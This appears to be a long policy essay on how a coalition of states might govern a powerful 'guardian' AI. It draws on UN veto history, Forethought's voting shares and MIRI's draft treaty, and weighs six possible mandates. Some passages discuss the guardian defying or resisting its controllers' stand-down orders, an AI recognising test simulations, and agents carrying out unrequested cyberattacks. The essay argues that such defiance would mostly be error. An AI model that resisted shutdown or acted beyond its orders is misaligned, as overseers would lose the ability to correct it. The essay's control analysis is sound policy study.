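Matthew Kramer, a legal philosopher, objects with the example of a gentle giant who could easily subjugate his neighbors but has no wish to and goes off to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks it would be strange to call the neighbors unfree, because their freedom depends on how likely the giant is to interfere. The objection is strong, but a guardian, unlike the giant, would watch other countries' laboratories every day and take orders from governments that change with elections.

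Pettit's complaint applies equally to a guardian that protects only members, since the coalition could also turn that guardian against outsiders. The complaint is an objection to letting only some states control such a powerful system, and it gives an excluded state no reason to want that system to leave it unprotected.

### Answering for preventive force

Buchanan and Keohane tried to design rules for a world in which some states will never consent and waiting can be fatal. They define preventive force as military action against a harm that is neither happening nor imminent, and they think it can be justified only within institutions that protect vulnerable countries from unjustified attacks. Under their proposal, a state that wanted to act would first make a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree in advance to let an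 impartial body investigate afterward whether its claims had been accurate and its use of force proportionate. The investigators would also examine the opponents' claims, so states that had opposed a justified operation could also face penalties.

If the Council blocked the operation, the state could take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which would have its own reviews before and after. Buchanan and Keohane anticipated that a powerful state might refuse to pay a penalty, so they suggested that it place assets in escrow beforehand, an arrangement used in the 1981 settlement of the hostage crisis between the United States and Iran. The Council could keep a permanent member from vetoing the investigators' findings by agreeing at the outset to treat votes on the review as procedural, which would let any nine members approve it.

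Under this scheme, the coalition would have to show the Council the guardian's evidence before acting against the laboratory. If the virus was going to escape within the hour, there would be no time for this, so the coalition would need advance approval covering all emergencies of that kind. Such approval is much closer to standing authority than to permission for a single operation.

The investigation afterward would also be difficult, because the guardian would have destroyed the samples. Even justified prevention usually looks unnecessary in hindsight. If the chance of a pandemic was one in 100, an operation that killed many people could still be worthwhile on average, but in 99 of 100 such cases there would have been no pandemic anyway. Investigators would therefore have to judge whether the evidence available at the time was good enough, and most of that evidence would come from the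 guardian.

The democratic fallback is poorly suited to a guardian. It was meant to judge a particular state's proposal, but if the democracies that own the guardian also serve as the fallback body, they would be approving their own operations. Buchanan and Keohane later grew skeptical of the fallback, partly because Russia and China would probably see it as a military alliance against them.

### A closed coalition or a deadlocked council

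Jordan Ryan, a former UN official, made a related criticism of Amodei's June proposal in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026). Ryan argues that a closed group of states would struggle with verification and legitimacy. Inspectors need to go where the risks are, which may be in countries the group doesn't trust, and states are less likely to accept rules they had no part in writing. Many developing countries are among the most exposed to biological and cyber dangers, because their hospitals have little spare capacity and their computer networks are poorly defended. Ryan objects that Amodei's essay presents these countries only as recipients of benefits.

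Ryan would begin with a UN General Assembly process on verifying frontier AI and give the most exposed states a central role in setting testing and reporting standards. A body broader than any single coalition would hold the power to restrict the most dangerous systems.

Ryan's model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The treaty recognizes only five states as nuclear powers and forbids its other parties to acquire nuclear weapons. About 190 states have joined anyway, partly in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise to negotiate disarmament. So governments will sometimes accept very unequal rules if they can bargain over them first and have a right to withdraw.

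Biological weapons have been harder to inspect. Ryan acknowledges that talks on verifying the ban on them collapsed in 2001, after about a decade of work, when the United States rejected the draft. Ryan concludes that designers of AI verification should start early, which is sensible, but the collapse also shows that one powerful government can block a process meant for all states.

Forethought had already made a similar case in January for preferring a coalition to a UN-led project. It expects a UN project to be less feasible, more vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council and more dependent on concessions to authoritarian countries. It concedes that its own plan would be less legitimate and less likely to include China, which could lead to a race or a conflict. It also calls its list of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

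Forethought's plan would compensate outsiders that gave up frontier training. Countries in good standing would share 10 percent of the project's equity, half of it divided equally and half by population, and would be promised that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. This gives outsiders mostly payment and little say, and the project's members would decide which countries were in good standing. The sovereignty promise would rule out much of what a global guardian is meant to do, probably including the operation against the laboratory.

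Deadlock in the Security Council could cost lives if the virus escaped while the Council argued. In 2004, a UN panel told states to bring their arguments for preventive force to the Council and saw no need to change the Council's role. *Jus Ad Bellum in the Age of WMD Proliferation* (2008) criticizes this approach as static. But deadlock can also prevent disasters. Claude compared the veto to "a fuse in an electrical circuit" because it shuts the system down when great powers are in sharp conflict. If a coalition ignored a Russian or Chinese veto and disabled a laboratory in one of those countries, it might prevent a pandemic but start a nuclear war.

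Forethought's worry about authoritarian governments is also reasonable. A dictatorship with a vote over the guardian might use that vote to hide its own weapons laboratories, or ask the guardian to treat its dissidents as a threat to peace. But a large share of humanity lives under such governments. If the coalition excludes all of these governments, their citizens will have no one to represent them in it, and a guardian with a global mandate would still act in their countries.

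## Would a guardian run by some states protect everyone, even from its controllers?

A coalition could have every right to run a global guardian and still run it mainly for its own benefit. Its members would give the orders, while most of the people they had promised to protect would live outside the coalition. A global mandate is compatible with control by only some states, but this arrangement creates a conflict of interest, which becomes serious when the danger comes from one of the controllers.

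### Serving people who don't give the orders

A trustee manages property for someone else, often a child, who can't tell the trustee what to do. Courts have never found this arrangement incoherent, but they have worried a good deal that trustees will be tempted to benefit themselves. In *Keech v Sandford*, a 1726 English case, a trustee held the lease of a market near London for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The Lord Chancellor made him hand it over, even though the child could not have obtained it otherwise. He feared that if trustees could profit from a landlord's refusal, they would not try very hard to get leases renewed for the people they served.

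A guardian's controllers would be in that trustee's position, except that they might have no court above them. States have been trustees on such terms. In 1947 the UN made the United States trustee of the Marshall Islands and other Pacific islands that American forces had taken from Japan. The United States promised to protect the islanders' health, but it tested nuclear weapons there. In March 1954 a bomb more than twice as powerful as its designers expected dropped fallout on inhabited atolls, and the islanders petitioned the UN to stop the tests. The UN's Trusteeship Council recommended precautions, and the tests continued until 1958. Because the islands were a "strategic" territory, final authority over the trust lay with the Security Council, where the United States had a veto.

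In most emergencies, a guardian's controllers would have little reason to cheat. None of them would want to shield a terrorist's virus, and if a virus escaped from a member's laboratory, that member's government would probably be the first to call for help. The hard case is a catastrophe that a controlling government intends, such as an invasion, or is willing to risk, for example by continuing an AI project it considers too valuable to stop. The guardian would then have to act against one of the states that give it orders.

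### The exemption in the UN Charter

The UN's founders dealt with the same case by exempting themselves. Under Article 27(3) of the United Nations Charter, a permanent member of the Security Council can veto enforcement against itself. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but as Lawfare's *Must Russia Abstain on Security Council Votes Regarding the Ukraine Crisis?* explains, this duty doesn't extend to coercive measures under Chapter VII.

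The four governments that sponsored the 1945 San Francisco conference defended the permanent members' veto in a joint statement, which the United Nations' *Article 27* reproduces. They argued that the permanent members would have the main responsibility for keeping the peace, and that nobody could expect them to act on "a decision in which they had not concurred". They added that the League of Nations had been worse, since every member of its Council had a veto.

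That explains why a great power shouldn't have to fight in someone else's war, but not why it should be able to protect itself. The British government's *A Commentary on the Charter of the United Nations* said more frankly that enforcement against a great power would mean a major war, and that if it came to that, the UN would already have failed and its members would have to do whatever seemed best. The Spectator (1945) reported that the American secretary of state, Edward Stettinius, similarly argued that if a great power turned aggressor, "voting was of no consequence". It also reported that many delegates were deeply disturbed.

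A second defense of the veto is that without it, there would have been no UN. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024) quotes Richard Goldstone, the judge who led the Kosovo commission, as saying there is "no question" that the great powers would otherwise have stayed out, though it questions whether the vetoes were inevitable. The Austrian philosopher Koechler complains that the sponsors proclaimed equal rights for all nations while exempting themselves.

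A guardian would weaken the first defense, because if it could disarm a great power without a major war, the founders' main reason for sparing great powers would no longer apply. It would strengthen the second, because a government has more reason to insist on an exemption from a police force that works. The states with the chips and engineers to build a guardian could refuse to build one that might be used against them.

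Russia showed in 2022 that the exemption covers even a full-scale invasion. On February 25, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Council voted on a draft resolution that deplored the aggression. Security Council Report's *S/2022/155* (2022) records that Albania and the United States wrote it and 81 states co-sponsored it. Eleven members voted in favor, China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, and Russia vetoed it. The sponsors had already weakened the text to win support. According to PBS's *United Nations Security Council holds meeting as Russian invasion of Ukraine continues*, they removed the reference to Chapter VII and changed "condemns" to "deplores".

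The argument that Russia had to abstain was stronger without Chapter VII, but Russia voted anyway and its vote counted. Russia's ambassador was also chairing the Council that month. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Ending Ukraine Crisis* records Ukraine's ambassador telling him that his words had "less value than a hole in a New York pretzel". The following week, 141 states deplored the invasion in the General Assembly, which can't order a state to stop an invasion.

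### Counting the votes

Forethought's plan has no clause like Article 27(3), but its voting shares have a similar effect. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. States in good standing would get 10 percent, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have alone. Major decisions, such as amending the treaty, enforcing the project's agreements or ruling on which countries are in good standing, would need two-thirds.

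If the coalition treated an order to its guardian as enforcement, nobody could use the guardian against the United States without American consent, because all the other shareholders together have only 48 percent. The nine founders have 67 percent, a third of a percentage point more than the two-thirds they need, so they could act even if every outsider voted no. The UN gives outsiders more protection, since the five permanent members can't order anything without the votes of four of the ten elected members.

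If the coalition treated orders to the guardian as routine, the United States could give them alone. It might also be able to make major decisions alone, because the draft treaty doesn't specify whether the required two-thirds is of all shares or only of those that vote. If only voting shares count, the founders would hold a much larger fraction of the shares that count. Companies that buy shares would get no votes, and unsold shares presumably wouldn't vote either. The draft lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, so the 10 percent for states in good standing might also carry no votes.

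| Which shares carry votes | United States | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 52% | 67% |
| All except the 23% for later buyers | 67.5% | 87% |
| Only the founders' shares | 77.6% | 100% |

In the second and third cases, the United States would have a two-thirds majority by itself. The project might well start this way, because outsiders would buy their shares in stages.

The plan's summary includes another safeguard, under which major decisions would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. This is probably the most important provision missing from the draft treaty, because the United States would have to persuade five other founders. But it would also let any four founders protect one of themselves, so it limits American power by giving more states a share in the exemption.

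Forethought also wants physical checks on an American takeover. The project would give every founder access to the data centers' kill switches. It would also encrypt the model's weights, if the technology allows, and divide them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree to decrypt them. These measures could stop the United States from misusing the AI, but they couldn't make the AI restrain the United States. A founder that had started a war could also use its switch to turn off the guardian before it interfered.

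MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, requires the United States and China to agree on policy, so each could block action against itself. But the two are rivals, and the draft supports each country's own efforts to check on the other. If American officials hid a forbidden training run, China couldn't get the Executive Council to punish them, but it would have strong reasons to look for the run, expose it and threaten to leave the agreement. The founding countries in Forethought's proposal are mostly close allies, which may be slower to accuse one another. Under MIRI's arrangement, though, the United States and China could agree to overlook each other's violations, and the other parties could do little about it.

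### Who would command it

Member states vote on whether a guardian acts, but someone also has to direct it hour to hour. American strategists considered this problem in the early 1960s, when their government proposed that all countries disarm down to police forces while the UN acquired a peace force no state could challenge. In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), the economist Thomas Schelling warned against expecting an ideal strategy for such a force, since it was hard enough to find one for the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union.

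Schelling left open who would command the force and how much freedom it would have. He remarked that a distrustful political authority might even copy the Roman Senate during Hannibal's invasion and appoint generals who commanded on alternate days. According to ancient accounts, two Roman consuls were alternating command in 216 BC when the more aggressive one led the army to destruction at Cannae on his day in charge. Dividing command among distrustful partners makes it harder for any one of them to seize a force, but it can also make the force less effective.

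*Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965) draws on another of Schelling's arguments. Unless the force was purely ceremonial, it would need a strategy, and countries would compete to set it. For a guardian, this contest would begin long before any vote on using it, because disabling an army's communications takes months or years of preparation, and someone has to decide which armies the guardian studies. Schelling noted that some contingencies were too politically sensitive for NATO to acknowledge or plan for. A plan for restraining a member would be at least as sensitive. If the controllers never let the guardian make one, it would be unprepared to stop their aggression even if its written mandate covered it.

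One solution is to keep the strongest states out of command. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn wanted to bar citizens of the twelve most populous countries from the peace force's top command and to keep its bases out of those countries. Sohn later suggested a command committee of five or seven people, preferably all from small nations and mostly from outside the two Cold War blocs. *Character and Mission* harshly criticizes this, finding no evidence that a committee could run such a force or that neutral countries would supply impartial commanders. It prefers Schelling's idea of basing the force inside the large industrial countries.

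Sohn's committee looks more practical for a guardian than for an army, because an AI could do much of the staff work that small countries might lack the experience for. Choosing bases is as hard as ever. Data centers in Iceland would depend on foreign chips and a few undersea cables, while American soldiers could walk into data centers in Virginia. *Character and Mission* argues that if no state can challenge a force, no state must be able to cripple it by withholding supplies. But Forethought's kill switches deliberately give the founders that power, because the founders also need protection from the force itself.

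### Rules that no controller can change alone

In every voting scheme, an accused controller gets a chance to block action during a crisis. The coalition could instead fix the rules in advance and make them very hard to change. Aarne and Petrie describe AI chips that would accept new rules only if each of several "approvers", probably major states or blocs, had signed them cryptographically. Those rules would govern which computations the chips may run. A coalition could adapt the idea by running its guardian on such chips and building in a standing order to resist any invasion, including one by a member.

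This would reverse the effect of a veto. In the Security Council, one vote stopped action against Russia. Under a fixed ruleset, a member planning an invasion would need every other approver's signature to remove the standing order, so any one of them could keep the victim protected.

But the approvers would first have to write that order, and the strongest might refuse to sign it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might accept a system in which a large majority could act against any one of them, if they were unsure enough which state that would be. The great powers had a fairly good idea in 1945, and a country with a long lead in AI would too.

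Interpreting the rules could be even harder. A chip can count computing operations, but Aarne and Petrie concede that whether a use is malicious often depends on what people do with the results. Recognizing an invasion also takes political judgment. When Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia in 1968, the Soviet government said that Czechoslovak leaders had invited them. A panel of officials or the guardian would have to decide whether such an invitation was real, and a panel that favored one member could exempt that member without changing the rules.

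The scheme's process for amendments gives outsiders their best protection but could also do the most damage. Because software has errors, the guardian might mistake a large naval exercise for an invasion fleet and disable the ships. If every approver had to sign the correction, a rival of that navy might refuse. Suppose there are nine approvers and each has an independent 90 percent chance of signing a necessary correction. The chance that all nine sign is 39 percent (0.9⁹), whereas the chance that at least six sign is about 99 percent. But if six signatures were enough, six states could exempt themselves or turn the rules against one of the other three.

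Aarne and Petrie would make every version of the rules expire, perhaps after three months, so that nobody could keep running an old one. The chips would then lock or fall back on a restrictive basic ruleset. A member planning a war might want the chips to lock, since a locked guardian protects nobody. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that if the approvers can't all agree on new rules, a majority could extend the current ones. With only three approvers, two could still coerce the third by refusing an extension.

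They are more worried that one state could secretly find a way around the controls on its own chips and then veto the repair. The other states could then be stuck with rules that only that state had escaped.

The approvers might also forbid future rules that favor or disadvantage particular states. Such a clause would be ideal for an excluded state, but Aarne and Petrie doubt anyone could write it precisely enough for a machine to enforce. They suggest that smaller states could share a signature as a bloc, which would give them some control over the rules.

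### An AI trained to be impartial

The rules could be less exact if the guardian had good judgment. The coalition could train it to care equally about people everywhere and let it work out what this requires in each case. Under Forethought's plan, a two-thirds majority of votes would set limits on the model specification, the document describing how the AI should behave. These limits include a ban on loyalty to a single country or person. An AI loyal to all nine founders together would satisfy that ban, so a global mandate would need a stronger clause requiring the AI to give a Kenyan's life the same weight as a Canadian's.

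The coalition would write that clause, the guardian would interpret it, and the coalition could change it by retraining the guardian. An excluded state would therefore have to trust both the training and the trainers. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can be certain how an AI will act in situations unlike those it trained on. An attack by one of the guardian's controllers would be such a situation, because the coalition could rehearse it only in simulations, which the guardian might recognize as tests.

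Impartiality may also conflict with obedience. The political scientist Morgenthau (1963) held in *The Political Conditions for an International Police Force* that a police force is reliable only if it is loyal to the political authorities and shares their ideas of law and justice. By that standard, a guardian that would stop its controllers from starting a war is unreliable. National police sometimes arrest ministers, but they can count on support from courts and other officials. A guardian that defied its controllers would have only its own judgment to rely on, unless some of them took its side.

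That judgment would need to be extremely good. In a hypothetical example, the controllers tell the guardian to stand down 1,000 times, 990 times to correct an honest mistake and ten times to cover for an attack by one of their own. If the guardian can tell the difference 95 percent of the time, it will rightly defy them nine or ten times and wrongly defy them about 50 times. About five out of six acts of defiance would be errors, and each would involve a very powerful AI ignoring an order to stop. The same problem will arise whenever honest orders to stand down are much more common than treacherous ones.

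A safer design would let the guardian refuse to take part in an attack but never let it resist being switched off. In 1956, such a guardian would have refused to help Britain and France bomb Egypt, but it wouldn't have stopped them from using their own aircraft. Its controllers would keep their full ability to correct it. Excluded states would gain some protection from the guardian, which may be the weapon they fear most, but none from the controllers' ordinary armies. The controllers could also remove that protection by retraining the guardian before the next war.

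### Protection from almost everyone

If only some states control the guardian, they can sensibly promise to protect every state from everyone except those who can block it. In practice the exception would be somewhat wider, because a controller can also block action against its friends, as Russia did for Syria. A ruleset with several approvers could narrow the exception, but only if the strongest states accepted the rules while they could still refuse and the coalition accepted that mistakes would be harder to fix.

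For many excluded states, the remaining protection would still be valuable. Ethiopia and Eritrea have much more to fear from each other than from any of Forethought's nine founders. Denmark, which is also not one of the nine, might value it less, because in January 2025 Donald Trump declined to rule out using force to acquire Greenland, part of the Danish kingdom. China would have even more reason to doubt a guardian that the United States could always stop from acting against American forces. States in that position would still need their own defense against the controllers. The most effective one might be a powerful AI, which the guardian would probably have orders to suppress.

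## Are there workable mandates between the two?

Denmark and China would have reason to doubt a global guardian that the United States could always hold back, but a members-only guardian would have no obligation to protect them. A coalition could try to improve on both by changing some of the terms. It could protect only its members but promise never to use the guardian against anyone else. It could also offer to defend outsiders that ask for help. It could protect everyone, but only from a few kinds of catastrophe. Or it could protect only members and let any state join. Governments have tried something like each of these, often in nuclear weapons policy, with mixed results.

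### A promise not to attack

The smallest change would be to add a clause to a members-only mandate forbidding members to use the guardian against other states. The guardian would still have no duty to help outsiders, but members could no longer order it to cripple a neighbor's power grid. This would reduce the fear that a coalition could switch its guardian from defense to attack overnight.

Nuclear powers make similar promises, called negative security assurances, to countries without nuclear weapons. A positive security assurance is a promise to help a victim. The United Nations' *Developments with Regard to Effective International Arrangements to Assure Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* (1995) recounts that in the 1960s non-aligned countries wanted a firm guarantee in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union preferred to deal with the matter outside the treaty,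 and the nuclear powers later made separate declarations. China promised unconditionally never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against countries that had none. The other four made an exception for any country that joined a nuclear power in attacking them or their allies.

A coalition might want a similar exception for states that side with a rival AI power. Kazakhstan, which works with both the American and the Chinese AI groups, could then struggle to tell whether the promise still covered it.

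Countries without nuclear weapons have been asking for a binding agreement ever since. In 1990 Nigeria argued that they had given up the bomb by joining the treaty, so the treaty's members should settle the assurances too. In December 1994 the General Assembly voted 168 to none to call for an early agreement. France, Britain and the United States abstained, maintaining that their existing pledges were firm. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* reports that the last draft at the treaty's 2026 review conference dropped or weakened the stronger wording on binding assurances. The conference ended without agreement, as the previous two had, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

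Some countries did better by bargaining as a region. Latin American governments agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of their territory. By 1979 all five nuclear powers had ratified a protocol promising not to use such weapons against these countries, though some attached conditions. Excluded states could likewise offer to keep dangerous AI projects out of a whole region in return for a binding promise from the coalition.

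Forethought's promise to respect the sovereignty of non-members "in good standing" is an assurance of this kind. To qualify, a country must not have tried to train a model above the project's computing limit without permission, and this must be verifiable. It must also have refrained from cyberattacks and other aggression against members. Qualifying countries would also get a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products and a fair share of newly valuable resources.

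These terms favor members. A non-member could invade another non-member and stay in good standing, because the rule counts only aggression against members. But a non-member might lose its standing by striking back at a member that had attacked it. And because the nine founders have enough votes to decide who qualifies, they could withdraw the promise from a country during a quarrel with it, when it needed the promise most.

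Outsiders would also struggle to detect violations. Everyone would know if a country used a nuclear weapon, but a guardian's sabotage might look like an ordinary equipment failure. And members could keep their promise about the guardian while attacking an outsider with their own armies, confident that the guardian would protect them from retaliation. The mandate could discourage this by ending the guardian's protection for any member that started a war.

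A harder problem arises when an excluded state's laboratory is about to release a deadly virus. The coalition would have to break its promise or make an exception for self-defense. Any exception wide enough to cover the laboratory would let the coalition decide for itself when an outsider had become dangerous.

### Protection on request

Under another arrangement, the guardian would defend members automatically and outsiders when their governments asked. Outsiders would have less reason to fear that the guardian would ignore an invasion. Unlike a global mandate, this arrangement wouldn't let the coalition send outsiders help that their governments hadn't requested.

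International law already has a rule of this kind. In the early 1980s the United States armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and laid mines in Nicaraguan waters. It claimed to be defending Nicaragua's neighbors, mainly El Salvador, where Nicaragua was allegedly arming other rebels. In *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice rejected this defense in 1986 by twelve votes to three. It held that supplying weapons to rebels is not an armed attack, and applied the rule that a victim must declare itself attacked and ask for help. El Salvador formally asked for help only in August 1984, long after the American operations had begun.

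The court also ruled that states may not jointly use force in response to wrongs less serious than an armed attack, or intervene in a country because of the ideology it has chosen. A guardian bound by this ruling could not rescue a country that had not asked for help, and so could not use a rescue as an excuse to invade.

A formal request may be too much to expect in an emergency, as the British judge Robert Jennings argued in his dissent. A cyberattack might cut off a government before it could ask for help. States could solve this by filing requests in advance that they could withdraw at any time.

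It can also be unclear who is entitled to ask for help. In December 1979 the Soviet Union said that Afghanistan's government had invited its troops, and those troops promptly killed the Afghan leader, Hafizullah Amin. A government that is endangering its own people won't ask for it. Rwanda's government held a seat on the UN Security Council in 1994 while its forces were taking part in the genocide.

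Even when a legitimate government asks for help, the coalition might not provide it. In Resolution 255 of 1968, the Security Council recognized that it "would have to act immediately" if anyone attacked or threatened a non-nuclear country with nuclear weapons. It also welcomed the intention of "certain States" to help victims that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ten members voted in favor, and Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstained.

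Under the UN Security Council's *Security assurances* (1995), better known as Resolution 984, the nuclear powers would bring such a case to the Council and seek help for the victim. Other states could respond to a victim's request with technical, medical, scientific or humanitarian aid, and the Council would recommend ways to obtain compensation from the aggressor. But the resolution did not oblige any state to fight, and an attacker that was a permanent member could veto the Council's help. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Negative security assurances*, non-aligned countries were disappointed that the Council did not go further.

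Ukraine relied on assurances like these. After the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine under Moscow's operational control. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and in December 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum. The United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994) lists six commitments. The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's borders, refrain from force and economic coercion, and not use nuclear weapons against it, with the usual exception. They also promised to seek help for Ukraine from the Security Council, but only in case of aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used". All four countries agreed to consult if questions arose. Euromaidan Press (2014) explained that Ukraine had demanded something closer to an alliance, which none of the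 three would accept.

The memorandum failed in two ways. Russia broke its promise not to attack when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it invaded in 2022. The promise of help arguably never applied, because Russia used conventional weapons. Even if it had applied, Russia could have vetoed help from the Security Council.

For *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can't Make Same Mistake with Putin*, Averre (2026) interviewed two people involved in the agreement. Steven Pifer, one of the American negotiators, recalled that the English text offered "assurances" while the Russian and Ukrainian versions used the word for "guarantees". Pifer had orders to put on record that the weaker English meaning applied. When the Ukrainians asked what Washington would do if Russia broke its word, the Americans told them not to expect paratroopers but promised to do "things". They never discussed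 those things in detail. In 2014 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, declined even to attend a planned consultation in Paris.

Leonid Kuchma, who signed for Ukraine as its president, now wants any new agreement to specify "exactly who does what, and under precisely what circumstances". A guardian AI would suit such an agreement because it could prepare a response to each kind of attack in advance. But the coalition would have to commit before it knew who the attacker was, and a powerful member might want to remain free to choose its response.

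The United States is again offering Ukraine an unclear guarantee. Euronews' *Zelenskyy asks US to clarify Article 5-like guarantee* (2026) reported in November that Ukraine's president wanted to know how the United States and Europe would respond to another Russian attack. *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine* (Zoria, 2026) reports that President Trump's envoy Jared Kushner said any guarantee would go to Congress and must be unlikely ever to be used. Ukraine had not yet seen a written commitment.

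The New Voice of Ukraine's *NATO allies conflicted over U.S. proposal on Ukraine security guarantees* (2026) relayed six NATO diplomats' concern that an inadequate response to a new attack on Ukraine could undermine confidence in Article 5. If a coalition promised to help outsiders and then ignored their requests, its own members might doubt that the guardian would protect them.

### A short list of catastrophes

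A coalition could instead start from a global mandate and limit the threats that trigger it. The guardian would protect every country, but only from engineered pandemics, uncontrolled AI and the use of nuclear weapons. It could act against these dangers anywhere, without the host government's consent, but would stay out of ordinary wars and internal politics. A government that feared an intervention like the one in Libya would have less reason to worry, because the guardian would have no authority to protect protesters or remove a ruler. But a country facing a conventional invasion, as Ukraine did in 2022, would get no help from it.

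Governments have written lists like this before. In 2005 they agreed that the responsibility to protect covered genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Three years later a cyclone left nearly 140,000 people dead or missing in Myanmar, and the military government obstructed foreign aid. France's foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, suggested using the principle to deliver aid without the government's permission. China and others objected that it did not cover natural disasters, and his suggestion was not adopted.

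A list is less effective when a powerful state judges its own case. Vladimir Putin justified the 2022 invasion of Ukraine partly by accusing Ukraine of genocide. That March, the International Court of Justice said it had no evidence to support the accusation and ordered Russia to suspend the invasion, but Russia kept fighting.

Each item on a guardian's list would also leave room for interpretation. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought for four days. A guardian told to ignore ordinary wars should have stayed out, but one told to prevent nuclear use might have intervened on the first night. The coalition could tell the guardian to wait until a government began preparing to launch, though by then it might be too late. Research on a dangerous virus is similarly ambiguous, since it can lead to a vaccine or a weapon.

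"Uncontrolled AI" would probably be the easiest item to abuse. A coalition that wanted to cripple a competitor could claim that the competitor's models were out of control. Read fairly, the item would also cover the swarm of OpenAI agents that carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, so the guardian would sometimes have to act against companies in its own members' countries.

Technical rules would settle only some of these cases. Aarne and Petrie think AI chips might detect and block training on some kinds of risky biological data. But a chip could hardly tell that it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. They suggest banning some particularly dangerous kinds of AI training and expecting developers of other powerful models to share safety test results. A guardian could likewise handle the clearest cases itself and refer the rest to people.

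If those people all worked for the coalition, the list would barely restrain it. An independent panel could decide instead, with some seats for excluded states, but it would have to work quickly. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, when one member demands an inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it within 12 hours. A guardian could likewise take steps that are easy to reverse, such as disconnecting a laboratory from the internet, unless the panel voted to stop it, but it would need the panel's approval before destroying anything.

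No state had used the chemical weapons procedure by 2025, partly because accusing another government is politically risky. A guardian could raise the alarm itself, so a panel might get many more cases. But the panel would matter only if the guardian obeyed it even when the coalition disagreed, which would require the coalition to give up some control.

### Membership open to everyone

The last option still protects only members but lets any state join if it meets published terms. These might include inspections of its laboratories and data centers, limits on AI training and a promise not to attack anyone. A state outside the coalition would still be unprotected, but the coalition couldn't keep it out indefinitely.

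NATO's Article 10 is much more restrictive, because any ally can block an applicant. Greece kept Macedonia out for more than a decade because of its name, until the country became North Macedonia and joined in 2020. Sweden waited almost two years after applying, mainly because of Turkey and Hungary. Unanimity also gets harder as a group grows. If each member has an independent 95 percent chance of accepting an applicant, a coalition of nine will accept it 63 percent of the time (0.95⁹), but an alliance of 32 only 19 percent (0.95³²).

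Publishing the terms wouldn't be enough if members could still vote as they liked. The UN Charter opens membership to peace-loving states that are able and willing to carry out its obligations, but applicants also need the Security Council's recommendation. In 1948 the International Court of Justice advised that UN members could not add conditions of their own. The Soviet Union and the Western powers still kept blocking each other's candidates until 1955, when a deal admitted sixteen countries at once.

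Forethought's plan has the same weakness. It invites all other countries to join, but a two-thirds vote could exclude an applicant that was willing to invest and follow the rules. To make membership truly open, a coalition would need an independent body to decide whether applicants had met the terms.

Open membership would reduce the fear of permanent exclusion, but some of the most endangered states might be unable to join. A guardian coalition might be as wary of applicants with territorial disputes as NATO was of Georgia and Ukraine. Other states might refuse to join because they depend on a rival for AI or don't want foreign inspectors.

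Existing members would also worry that a hostile state might join to study the guardian's weaknesses or obstruct its decisions. The coalition could protect new members immediately and give them votes later, but until then they would have protection without control, like states under a global mandate.

Open membership doesn't automatically turn collective defense into collective security. In 1974 Turkey invaded Cyprus after a coup backed by Greece's military government, and the two NATO allies came close to war. NATO's treaty did not require the other allies to defend either one against the other. Greece withdrew its forces from NATO's military command and did not return until 1980. By Lagon's test, a coalition of any size becomes a collective security system only when it commits its guardian to act against an aggressor among its own members.

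The need for that commitment would grow long before everyone had joined. The UN's 193 members form 18,528 possible pairs of opponents. If nine states form the coalition, only 36 of those pairs, or 0.2 percent, are between members. If 97 join, the share is 25 percent, and if 137 join, it passes half. Countries are much more likely to fight some opponents than others, so the first pair of serious rivals to join would matter more than the total number of pairs. Before such rivals join, the coalition should therefore commit its guardian to stopping wars between members, since either rival might later vote against the rule.

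### The six mandates compared

The scores below run from 1 (very little) to 5 (a great deal) and are rough judgments based on the assumption that the coalition still gives the guardian its orders. The scores shouldn't be added up, because a high score for license to intervene means more freedom to act in other countries, which could protect or endanger an excluded state.

| Mandate | Protection of outsiders | License to intervene | Restraint on controllers | Ease of agreement |
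|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members-only** | 1: only side benefits, such as fewer epidemics | 3: dangers that spread would draw the guardian abroad | 1: members could use it against outsiders | 5: members protect themselves and give up little |
| **Members-only, with a promise not to attack** | 2: less danger from the guardian, but no help | 2: self-defense only, though members would define it | 2: limits the guardian but not members' armies | 4: the promise is cheap if nobody can check it |
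| **Protection on request** | 3: helps governments that ask, if the coalition answers | 3: adds only operations that a government has invited | 2: a victim could ask for help against a member, but the member might block it | 3: members may have to join strangers' wars |
| **Short list of catastrophes** | 3: covers everyone, but not against ordinary invasion | 4: needs no consent, but only for listed dangers | 2: covers members' laboratories, but the coalition interprets the list | 3: most states fear these dangers, but strong ones may resist inspection |
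| **Open membership** | 3: full protection for states that can join, none for the rest | 3: much the same as members-only | 3: new members could eventually outvote the founders | 2: founders must defend states they didn't choose |
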